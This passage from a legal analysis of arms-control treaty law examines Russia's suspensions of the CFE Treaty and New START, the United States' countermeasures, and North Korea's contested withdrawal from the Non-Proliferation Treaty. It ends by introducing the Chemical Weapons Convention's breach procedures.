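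These reasons fit Article 60 poorly, because in most of them Russia did not allege a violation. The treaty did not forbid alliances from admitting members, the Baltic states could not breach a treaty they had never joined, and a state that signs an amendment is not bound to ratify it. The claim about NATO's limits concerned an essential provision, but the treaty assigned states to the two groups by name, according to their alliances in 1990, and the new NATO members were still in the eastern group. Russia could reasonably complain that the treaty had become lopsided, but this did not show that anyone had broken it.

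Early press reports linked the suspension to American plans for missile defences in Europe. Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty*, a legal blog post from April 2007, points out that these plans did not breach the treaty either, since the interceptors were aimed at long-range missiles, which it did not cover. One reader suggested Russia might instead argue that performance had become impossible, or that circumstances had fundamentally changed since 1990, but thought every available argument would be very hard to establish.

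The second suggestion came closest to Russia's actual complaint. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state may end or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations the parties still have to perform. Russia would have struggled to meet this test, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and NATO had begun to expand before Russia signed the adapted treaty.

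Russia also cited exceptional circumstances affecting its security and waited 150 days before it stopped performing. These steps resemble the requirements of the CFE Treaty's withdrawal clause, which are extraordinary events and 150 days' notice. Russia seems to have reasoned that a state entitled to leave a treaty may take the smaller step of suspending it. Yoo and Delahunty had made a similar argument about the American president's powers, and the argument is no stronger in international law here than it was for the ABM Treaty. The other parties had not agreed that Russia could remain in the treaty and receive their data while sending none of its own, as it did for the next four years.

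### NATO's responses in 2011 and 2023

In November 2011 the United States and the other NATO members in the CFE Treaty stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspectors. They kept exchanging data and inspections with the remaining parties, stayed within the numerical limits, and offered to resume full performance if Russia did.

Withholding information from Russia in response to its suspension of the CFE Treaty did not wrong the innocent parties, because a state can still send them its data. Exceeding a tank limit would have wronged them as well as Russia. Withholding information therefore fits the rules on countermeasures, and it could also fit Article 60's rule for specially affected states.

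Russia never resumed implementing the CFE Treaty after suspending it in 2007. It stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015, and in 2023 it used the withdrawal clause, citing further NATO enlargement. The withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, nearly sixteen years after the suspension began.

NATO announced the same day that its members that were party to the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary, in accordance with their rights under international law. The American suspension took effect on 7 December and applied to every remaining party. Russia's withdrawal was not a breach, so it gave the allies no new ground for suspension under Article 60. The United States relied on fundamental change of circumstances, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party, had removed an essential basis of consent and transformed the remaining obligations.

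The allies' argument for suspending the CFE Treaty was stronger than any Russia had in 2007, because the treaty existed to balance the forces of two sides and the largest army on one side was no longer under any limit. Still, the allies chose a suspension with no end date, the kind of measure they had objected to when Russia took it.

### From refused inspections to the suspension of New START

New START, which entered into force in February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make eighteen inspections a year. The two countries exchanged full data twice a year, notified each other when missiles and bombers moved or changed status, and shared telemetry from an agreed number of test launches. A Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems.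 By February 2023 the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), published in a journal of the American Society of International Law.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States ended the pause in June 2022 and told Russia on 8 August that it intended to inspect a site. Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection. It said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, giving the Americans an unfair advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors had visas and usable routes, and that the treaty's exemption was for specific conditions at specific sites.

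The American reading is more persuasive, because a clause that let one party exempt its whole arsenal at will would leave the other with no effective right to inspect it.

In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting of New START's consultative commission four days before it was due to start and would not set a new date. In January 2023 the State Department reported both refusals to Congress as violations. Russia denied the violations, made accusations of its own and, on 8 February, declared its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty.

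Putin announced the suspension thirteen days later, stressing that Russia was not withdrawing. He signed the law on 28 February, six days after parliament approved it, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website that tracks the country's arsenal. Under the law, only the president can decide to return to the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. Russia formally suspended the whole treaty but promised to observe the numerical limits until the treaty expired and to continue announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

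Invoking New START's withdrawal clause would have ended the treaty after three months' notice, while suspension gave Russia something to bargain with. Putin said Russia would not resume implementation unless the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, concludes that Russia kept the legal relationship alive to pressure the United States over its Ukraine policy. Putin's conditions support this conclusion, because the United States could not have met them by allowing inspections or correcting anything about its weapons.

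### Russia's claim of material breach

In its statement of 21 February 2023, the Russian Foreign Ministry justified suspending New START by saying that the United States was in material breach and that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. It did not cite any article of the Vienna Convention.

Russia's most specific breach claim concerned launchers and bombers that the United States no longer counted under the treaty. Russia's foreign ministry put the number at more than 100. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* identifies 56 submarine launchers for Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States said it had converted them so that they could no longer use nuclear weapons, but Russia said it could not confirm this. On 1 March 2023 the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed,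 so it was over the limit if even one of the converted items still counted.

In *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), the U.S. State Department replied that it had shown Russia the conversion procedures and the converted items, as the treaty required. It also said that both sides had reached an understanding on extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers. Russia could have inspected the results, but it had not announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020. Outsiders cannot settle the technical question, but Russia weakened its case by not inspecting.

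The timing also weakened Russia's case. Russia had complained about the conversions for years, yet in 2021 it agreed to extend the treaty to 2026. Under Article 45, it may therefore have lost the right to invoke them as a breach. Russia could answer that it had never stopped protesting, but it had reaffirmed its commitment to New START less than two weeks before suspending it, and nothing about the converted weapons had changed in between.

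The ministry's other charges concerned American missile defences, sanctions that hindered inspections, and help for Ukrainian attacks on bases the treaty covered. The attacks gave Russia a real security reason to be careful about admitting inspectors to those bases, but they do not explain why it also closed every other site, or why it did so months before the attacks.

### The argument from fundamental change of circumstances

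The ministry based its second ground on New START's preamble, which refers to mutual trust, cooperation and the principle that one state's security should not come at another's expense. The ministry said that Russia would not have signed the treaty without those principles, and that the United States now sought Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, and Marshall Brown, who also worked on the treaty, rejected this in March 2023. According to Parsie's summary, they replied that the treaty has no provision for suspension and that American help for Ukraine neither affected the basis of the obligations nor transformed their extent. The State Department likewise said that the war did not excuse Russia from the treaty.

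The ministry can partly answer the first point by citing the preamble, where the parties recorded the importance of trust. But Cold War rivals had concluded arms control treaties with very little trust, and a treaty that lapsed whenever relations became hostile would be unavailable when it was most useful.

Russia has no good answer on the second point, Article 62's requirement that the obligations themselves change radically. After February 2022, New START still required Russia to keep to the same limits, receive inspectors and send data. Inspections had become more awkward politically and perhaps riskier at some bases, but that did not radically change the obligation to accept them. Russia's promise to keep to the limits also undercut its claim, because it showed that the core of the treaty was still possible and useful to perform.

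Article 62 also bars a state from relying on a change of circumstances that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to another party to the treaty. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violated the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force, an obligation Russia owes to all members, including the United States. Most of the hostility Russia complained of was a response to that invasion.

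The United States rejected Russia's use of this ground to suspend New START, then relied on it eight months later to suspend the CFE Treaty. The two positions are compatible because the circumstances differed. In February 2023, the United States was still complying with New START and asking Russia to do the same. By November 2023, Russia had left the CFE Treaty, so limits designed to balance Russian forces no longer applied to Russia.

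### Why Washington answered with countermeasures

The United States told Russia in a diplomatic note on 14 March 2023 that the suspension of New START was legally invalid. A valid suspension would have released both countries from their treaty obligations, and their promises to keep the limits would have been only voluntary. In the American view, Russia was still legally bound by the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and every missed inspection or notification was a further violation.

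The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) found that Russia had violated five obligations. The department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) described four countermeasures, in which the United States stopped doing largely the same things as Russia.

| Obligation | Russia's conduct | American response |
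|---|---|---|
| **Inspections** (Article XI and Part Five of the protocol) | Refused them from August 2022 | From June 2023, revoked visas for Russian inspectors and clearances for their aircraft |
| **Data updates twice a year** (Part Four) | Sent none from March 2023 | Withheld its own from 30 March 2023, but published its overall totals in May |
| **Notifications** (Article VII and Part Four) | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Withheld its own from 1 June 2023 |
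| **Telemetry** (Article IX and Part Seven) | Refused to discuss which launches to cover | Provided none |
| **Consultative commission** (Part Six) | Refused to meet | Offered to go on meeting |
| **Numerical limits** (Article II) | Promised to keep them | Kept them |

The United States could also have suspended or terminated New START under Article 60, since inspections were essential to the treaty and Russia's refusal to allow them was very probably a material breach. A senior official said that countermeasures let Washington respond "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves", and that the aim was to bring Russia back into compliance. The United States wanted New START's limits to survive in 2023, whereas in the INF dispute it had suspended a ban that it no longer wanted to observe.

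The individual countermeasures probably put little pressure on Russia. Revoking inspectors' visas, for example, took away a right Russia had not tried to use for three years. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave another justification, that Russia should not receive benefits from a treaty it refused to observe. That is a sensible political reason, but the law does not permit countermeasures for that purpose. The countermeasures met the formal conditions, since the United States announced them in advance and offered to reverse them, but they did not change Russia's conduct before the treaty expired.

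### What the United States could no longer know

Countries can count each other's missile silos, submarines and bombers fairly well by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile. New START therefore combined declarations with inspections. Twice a year each country declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile or submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts had to state how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year, so a country that made a false declaration risked being caught. Between declarations, the countries notified each other of changes, for example when a submarine went into long-term maintenance and the warheads on its missiles no longer counted.

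Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Even a small increase could therefore put Russia over the limit, and the United States had lost its best means of detecting one. For 2022, the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit all year. For 2023, it thought Russia had probably complied. For 2024, it again could not determine compliance and thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year, but it said with high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits.

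The department added that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact figure. But the United States had to treat a possible violation of the central limit as a "serious compliance concern" without being able to confirm or dismiss it. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits but refused to discuss the concern or provide information that might have eased it.

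Critics thought the American government was too relaxed. Parsie reports that Matthew Costlow found the favourable finding for 2023 hard to believe, because Russia had been near the limit and had since fielded more missiles able to carry several warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) criticized Gottemoeller and Brown for writing that the suspension did not jeopardize the supreme interests of the United States. While seeking the treaty's ratification in 2010, the Obama administration had argued that going without inspections was dangerous.

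This criticism is right that the two positions are in tension, but they concern different amounts of risk. A few extra warheads would have broken the treaty without changing the balance between arsenals of this size, and the department found that Russia's violations did not threaten national security. That judgement would have become harder to defend each year as the last reliable figures grew older.

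The policy preserved some of the treaty's benefits. Both countries apparently stayed at or near the limits for three years, neither began a large build-up, and they continued to announce missile launches. The American countermeasures reduced Russia's knowledge of American forces, although the published totals limited the loss. Johnson, in *Sealing Pandora's Box*, called the treaty defunct in practice while it was still legally valid. "Defunct" is accurate for the verification system but too strong for the limits.

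### Expiry and the situation since

New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries voluntarily keep the limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but in an interview published in January 2026 he said, "If it expires, it expires," according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

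New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) repeated both grounds for the suspension and complained that Washington had never formally answered the offer. It said neither country was now bound by the treaty or by the parallel promises to observe its limits. The same day, Trump called for a new and better treaty. Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

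It is unclear whether the two governments had an informal understanding. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months during talks. But in the news report *State Department Official*, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary responsible for arms control, said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to maintain the limits.

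The six months passed without a dialogue on limits, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) still found no negotiations under way with Russia or China.

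Without a treaty, either country may legally add warheads to missiles it already has. Gottemoeller warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that if the United States started a race to do so, Russia could move ahead, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Before New START expired, Johnson argued that the United States should keep observing the treaty's limits on its own, even if Russia exceeded them, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. Russia's suspension makes that advice harder to follow, because the United States would need to know roughly how many warheads Russia had deployed, and the last declared figure is more than four years old.

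### Whether treaty law has a rule for long suspensions

Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty lasted almost sixteen years, and its suspension of New START lasted almost three. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student post on the Fordham International Law Journal's blog, argues that these suspensions, or at least that of New START, reveal a gap in the Vienna Convention. The Convention does not state how long a suspension may last, how much of a treaty it may cover, or what follows when it disables the mechanisms that make the treaty work.

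The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets no deadline for a state that has suspended a treaty to either resume performance or withdraw. The duty not to obstruct the treaty's resumption still applies during the suspension, but it does not require inspections.

The Convention addresses the scope of a suspension more fully than the post suggests. Under Article 44, a state that relies on a fundamental change of circumstances must normally suspend the whole treaty. It may suspend particular clauses only if the ground concerns those clauses alone, they are separable, the other party did not regard them as essential when it consented, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. Russia could hardly have met these conditions for the inspection rules. It avoided the problem by suspending the entire treaty and then volunteering to keep the limits. This left a treaty with limits and no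 verification, the result Article 44 is supposed to prevent, but only because the United States went along with it.

The law also covers invalid suspensions, and both of Russia's were probably invalid. If so, Russia was in breach from the first missed inspection, and the other parties could use any of the remedies for a breach. In 2023 the United States chose the mildest. It had no way to get a binding ruling on whether Russia's grounds were valid or to make Russia admit inspectors, and a more detailed law of suspension would not provide either.

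A fixed maximum duration for suspensions could do harm. If Russia had been obliged to resume New START or leave after a year, it might well have left in early 2024, ending the limits two years sooner. In the CFE case, a deadline would have done less harm because Russia no longer considered itself bound by that treaty's limits.

The post's proposal to preserve basic verification and information sharing during a dispute is more useful. Article 60 already lets negotiators write special rules for breach into a treaty, so they could require data exchanges and meetings to continue while the parties argue over everything else. A government could still stop, but it would have to break a rule written for that situation. Negotiators could also put some of these duties in a separate agreement. Russia and the United States kept announcing their missile launches throughout the suspension of New START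 because that duty came from the 1988 agreement, which neither had suspended.

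## North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty while under investigation

North Korea was the first state to use the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). North Korea was itself accused of a violation, whereas in the INF dispute the accuser withdrew. It first gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit places where they hoped to find evidence of undeclared plutonium. For almost ten years before it announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, it claimed a position similar to Russia's in 2023, when Russia stayed in New START but refused its inspections. The other parties to the NPT have never formally decided whether North Korea left.

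### From the plutonium discrepancy to the withdrawal

States that promise under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then let inspectors into a site at Yongbyon that included a reactor and a small plant for separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty, inspectors concluded from evidence at the site that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported.

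The inspectors asked to see other sites nearby, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board of Governors then backed a special inspection, which goes beyond the places a state has declared. On 12 March 1993 North Korea responded by giving three months' notice of withdrawal. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit and the inspectors' alleged bias. It did not offer to admit the inspectors during the notice period.

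The United Nations Security Council did little more than call on North Korea, on 11 May, to reconsider, and China would not support anything compulsory. As Evans (2021) recounts in *Going, Going, Gone?*, North Korea announced on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, that it would "suspend" the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. It then claimed a "unique status" under the NPT and said it did not have to let inspectors do the work its safeguards agreement required. In October 1994 it accepted restraints on its plutonium production in the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States.

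That arrangement broke down in October 2002, when the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it lifted the suspension of its withdrawal and declared that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, because by its count all but one day of the notice period had passed in 1993.

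### Whether a state can pause its notice

The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but does not mention pausing one. If North Korea's announcement of June 1993 amounted to a revocation, the country had to give new notice in 2003 and wait three months.

This is the better reading, because notice gives the other parties time to persuade the departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. If a state could suspend its notice on the last day and resume it years later, it could keep the option to leave on one day's notice indefinitely. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that if North Korea was relying on the 1993 notice, it had to rely on the reasons in that notice, and a military exercise held ten years earlier could hardly justify leaving in 2003.

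Even so, a defective notice may only have delayed the withdrawal. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012) follows the jurist Masahiko Asada, who concluded that North Korea left on 10 April 2003, three months after its second announcement. Asada regards the rules on notice as duties of the departing state, not as conditions of a valid withdrawal. A state that fails to notify some of the parties, or does not fully explain its reasons, would owe reparation, at least in theory, but its withdrawal would still be valid. Asada compares this with self-defence under the UN Charter, which states must report to the Security Council. They often fail to do so, but their action still counts as self-defence.

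The comparison is imperfect because a state under attack cannot wait, and the withdrawal clause is partly meant to delay a state's exit. Asada's date largely avoids this problem, since it gave the other parties their full three months' notice. On the opposite view, North Korea never gave valid notice and is still a party to the treaty.

### Whether North Korea had sufficient grounds

The NPT allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events related to its subject matter. In 1993 North Korea cited US-South Korean military exercises and biased IAEA inspectors, but Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons. They point out that such exercises had taken place many times without prompting a withdrawal, and did not involve nuclear weapons, which the United States had removed from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that inspector bias, even if real, would not relate to the treaty's subject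 matter. This second argument is less convincing because the NPT itself requires safeguards, so a complaint of unfair treatment by the IAEA would be a complaint about how the treaty was working.

In 2003 North Korea added that President George W. Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was threatening it with a pre-emptive attack and a blockade. A threatened attack concerns a country's supreme interests. But Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, did not accept that the circumstances were extraordinary, because the unresolved state of war in Korea and the American nuclear arsenal already existed when North Korea joined the treaty.

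Joyner argues that these objections do not affect the outcome, because the withdrawing state judges its own grounds and need only act in good faith, which means not using those grounds as a pretext. Joyner cites the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, when no state, including Russia, disputed that the American reasons were valid. This example supports the argument only modestly, because a government may stay silent for political reasons without accepting the legal argument.

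Governments did not press a legal challenge to North Korea's stated grounds for withdrawing from the NPT. In April 1993 the United States, Britain and Russia, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official documents, jointly questioned whether those grounds were extraordinary events related to the treaty, but they did not pursue the question. In April 2003 the Security Council only expressed concern. Evans cites the jurists den Dekker and Coppen, who found that no state had challenged the legality of North Korea's grounds.

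### Whether a violator may withdraw

The withdrawal clause does not require a state to be in compliance before it leaves. Nielsen and Simpson attribute this to the negotiations, in which governments concentrated on withdrawals prompted by another party's violation or an outside threat and seem to have given little thought to a state leaving without either.

The best argument against North Korea is that it did not withdraw in good faith. It announced its withdrawal after the IAEA's board had demanded access, and did not offer that access while it was still bound by the treaty. This suggests that it was leaving to avoid the inspection. Ahlström contrasts North Korea, which invoked the withdrawal clause after it had already broken the NPT, with the United States, which left the ABM Treaty because its planned defences would have violated it.

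A rule against withdrawal by violators would be hard to apply, because someone would first have to establish the violation. The treaty's central ban is on "manufacturing" nuclear weapons, which Evans reads narrowly as assembling a weapon or, at most, building its key components. On that reading, undeclared plutonium shows a breach of safeguards but not necessarily of the ban. A government that wanted to keep a suspected violator in the treaty would therefore face the kind of dispute over proof that withdrawal clauses let states avoid. Winning that dispute would keep the suspect legally bound but would not bring inspectors any closer to gaining access.

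### Responsibility for violations before withdrawal

North Korea's liability for what it did as a party is more straightforward, because under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention that liability survives withdrawal. North Korea submitted the incorrect plutonium report, refused the special inspection in 1993 and expelled inspectors in December 2002, all before 11 January 2003, the earliest date on which it could have left the treaty. It is responsible for any breaches these acts involved, whichever view of the withdrawal is correct. Joyner adds that a state would also remain responsible for giving defective notice.

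However, Article 70 does not extend the ban on nuclear weapons after a state withdraws. A former party would be bound only if general international law also prohibited it from acquiring them, and Evans thinks it probably does not. The legal significance of North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, therefore depends on whether the country was still a party. If it was, the test was strong evidence that it had broken the ban on making weapons, but if it had left in 2003, making a weapon afterwards did not violate the treaty.

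North Korea could still be responsible for work it did on the weapon before withdrawing. Evans cites the legal writer M. Liles, who reports that many experts doubt that North Korea acquired its weapons technology only after leaving. If it had already made important components by January 2003, it violated the NPT while still a party. But it would be hard to prove when it made them, because the inspectors had left. The NPT also gives no court jurisdiction over such a claim.

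### Safeguards and supplied equipment

The standard safeguards agreement remains in force only while a state is party to the NPT. A state could therefore acquire nuclear technology as a member, withdraw, and then use it for weapons without inspectors present. Bunn and Timerbaev argue that this defeats the terms of the original supply. The NPT permits nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, so in their view safeguards should stay on those items after withdrawal. They would also keep safeguards on all the facilities a state had used for peaceful purposes as a party, because by joining the NPT it had told the world that it would use them only for those purposes.

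This is a reasonable principle, but it would be hard to enforce against a state that had joined without expressly accepting it. A supplier could solve part of the problem by making each sale conditional on continued safeguards or a right to take the equipment back.

Even a right of return might not have achieved much in North Korea, because suppliers could have demanded their equipment back but not the knowledge the country had gained. The Soviet Union trained North Korean engineers in the 1950s and supplied a research reactor with fuel in the 1960s, and China also helped. This assistance began long before North Korea joined the NPT, and the country later learned to mine and refine uranium and to build its own reactors and plutonium separation plant.

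### The purpose of notifying the Security Council

Some governments asked why the NPT's drafters had required notice to the Security Council when they adapted the withdrawal clause of the 1963 test ban treaty. In February 1968 Brazil objected that the UN Charter gave the Council responsibility for peace and security, not a part in the "mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". It also complained that the Council would include states outside the NPT. Brazil would have preferred to notify only the three depositary governments.

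The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. In March the Soviet delegate gave a fuller answer, saying that the other parties should hear a withdrawing state's reasons from the state itself, and that receiving the notice and reasons directly would help the Council carry out its functions. Mohamed Shaker, whose history of the treaty Nielsen and Simpson draw on, adds that a withdrawal might mean the state was about to acquire nuclear weapons, which would justify a Council investigation.

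The notice was therefore meant to alert the Council to a possible threat to peace and give it three months to respond. It did not give the Council authority to decide what counted as "extraordinary events". The 1962 draft of the test ban treaty by the United States and Britain came closer to a review procedure, since it would have let a state that wanted to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. That provision was dropped during negotiations with the Soviet Union, and the NPT has no equivalent.

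Bunn and Timerbaev think the UN Charter allows the Security Council to delay or even prevent a withdrawal, while Joyner denies that the Council can declare one ineffective. These positions are partly compatible, because the Council could impose new obligations on a state without ruling that it was still a party. Either decision would need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In 2003 China and Russia insisted on negotiations, and the Council took no action against North Korea's withdrawal.

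The Council became firmer only after North Korea tested nuclear weapons. It condemned the withdrawal announcement in 2006, and after a second test in 2009 it demanded in Resolution 1874 that North Korea immediately retract the announcement and return to the NPT at an early date. Evans considers whether the Council may order a state to rejoin a treaty it left under the treaty's own withdrawal clause, and is inclined to think the weapons programme was a serious enough threat to justify such an order.

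### North Korea's unsettled status

Evans reads Resolution 1874 as an implicit acknowledgement that North Korea had left the treaty, since a state cannot return to a treaty it is still in. But the demand that North Korea retract its announcement supports the view that it was still a party equally well, since it could not retract a completed withdrawal. Other governments have been similarly ambiguous. In 2005 the G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implied that it was still bound.

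The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the May 2026 Review Conference, states that the other parties do not recognize the withdrawal as legally valid. Dozens of them issued a joint statement of concern about North Korea at the conference, as they had at earlier ones. But the other parties have never adopted a decision that North Korea remains a party.

The other parties to the NPT have some reason to leave the status of North Korea's withdrawal unresolved. If they accepted the withdrawal, they would give up the argument that North Korea's weapons violate the treaty and would show other states that a late and poorly explained notice is good enough. If they formally rejected it, they would have to say what they meant to do about a party that had tested nuclear weapons. Leaving the question open lets them condemn the weapons without accepting or rejecting the withdrawal,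 but it also means there is no clear precedent for the next state that withdraws.

### Proposals to attach consequences to withdrawal

North Korea's exit prompted several proposals, most of them aimed at the NPT parties' 2005 Review Conference. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General had already recommended that any notice of withdrawal should trigger immediate verification of the state's compliance, ordered by the Security Council if necessary. This was probably the most useful idea for a case like North Korea's, because inspectors could have gathered evidence before the state left. The panel also wanted the Council to hold a departing state responsible for earlier violations.

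| Proposed by | Main proposals in 2005 |
|---|---|
| **European Union** | Keep all nuclear facilities and material under safeguards after withdrawal; freeze foreign-supplied items, with a view to dismantling or returning them; affirm that a withdrawal could threaten international peace |
| **United States** | Hold a prompt Security Council meeting after any notice; hold the departing state accountable for violations |
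| **Japan** | Reaffirm responsibility for past violations; urge suppliers to secure a right to the return or neutralization of what they had supplied |
| **Australia and New Zealand** | Establish that parties cannot evade their commitments by withdrawing |
| **Russia** | Use political measures and procedures to make states more responsible in deciding to withdraw, without revising the treaty |

The 2005 conference could not agree on any substantive conclusions, so it adopted none of these proposals. The proposals overlapped on responsibility for past violations, where they mostly restated existing law, and differed more over new obligations. The United States wanted violators to face consequences but also told the conference that withdrawal was a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev considered this inconsistent with the American position in the original negotiations. In a 2007 working paper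 on withdrawal by treaty violators, the United States conceded that the NPT gives nobody the power to stop a withdrawal on the ground that the reasons for it are frivolous.

States without nuclear weapons may also have had a reason to keep withdrawal easy. Evans recounts that during the original negotiations many of them suggested they might leave the treaty if others broke their obligations, including the nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament. New penalties for withdrawal would weaken that threat.

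Bunn and Timerbaev suggested avoiding the conference by having the Security Council and the IAEA adopt their own guidance. The Council did part of this in September 2009, when it undertook in Resolution 1887 to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations committed before leaving. It did not set a penalty or require inspections when a state gives notice.

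#### The 2026 Review Conference

The United Nations expected the 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, to consider measures on withdrawal. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2026), a working paper from eleven governments including Australia, Canada and Sweden, listed "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects. But the conference adopted no such measures because it ended without an agreed outcome document.

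The 2026 NPT Review Conference could not agree on a sentence about North Korea. The first draft expressed concern about the country's nuclear and missile programmes. The conference president removed that clause from the next version, and several states objected. The final draft did not mention North Korea, apparently because of Russian objections, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records South Korea's regret that the document could not convey "even a simple message".

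The Review Conference failed mainly over Iran. The United States insisted on text stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to be singled out. It was the third Review Conference in a row to end without agreement. The first failed over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the second over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Because a final document needs consensus, a dispute over any of its subjects can also block a decision on withdrawal. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

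### A possible Iranian withdrawal

Iranian officials have repeatedly threatened to leave the NPT since the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. In 2012, when Iran was complaining of sanctions, cyberattacks on its facilities and the killing of its nuclear scientists, Joyner had already concluded that it could leave the treaty on its own judgement. Evans, writing after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, considers Iran's grounds arguably more defensible than those in earlier withdrawals, but doubts that leaving would be wise because it could bring more sanctions, isolation or war.

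Iran's legal case for withdrawal has since become stronger. The United States and Israel bombed its safeguarded nuclear facilities in 2025, the UN then restored sanctions on Iran, and the two states attacked the country again in 2026. An attack on facilities under IAEA safeguards relates to the NPT's subject matter much more directly than a military exercise in South Korea did. Even so, Iran was still a party in May 2026, when it attended the Review Conference and said its nuclear programme was peaceful.

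The IAEA had unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material and activities at several Iranian sites. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal before answering them, it would be doing so during an investigation, as North Korea did in 1993. Iran would remain responsible for any earlier violations, but the NPT would not require it to admit inspectors after the three-month notice period.

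## Treaty bodies that impose their own penalties: Syria and Iran

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalty for violations, and the Security Council could not agree on one when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Negotiators can avoid this gap by writing a breach procedure into the agreement, as Article 60(4) of the Vienna Convention allows. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's right to vote, which they did to Syria in 2021. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one participant could bring back United Nations sanctions after thirty days, and France, Germany and Britain used this procedure in 2025. None of the accusing governments had to invoke a material breach under Article 60 or leave the agreement.

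### From suspicion to penalty under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, possessing and using chemical weapons, and requires members to declare and destroy any they have. Its 193 members make up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and all of them sit in its Conference of the States Parties. A smaller Executive Council handles business between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. Articles IX and XII, which some proposed AI treaties copy, divide the handling of a suspected violation among these bodies.

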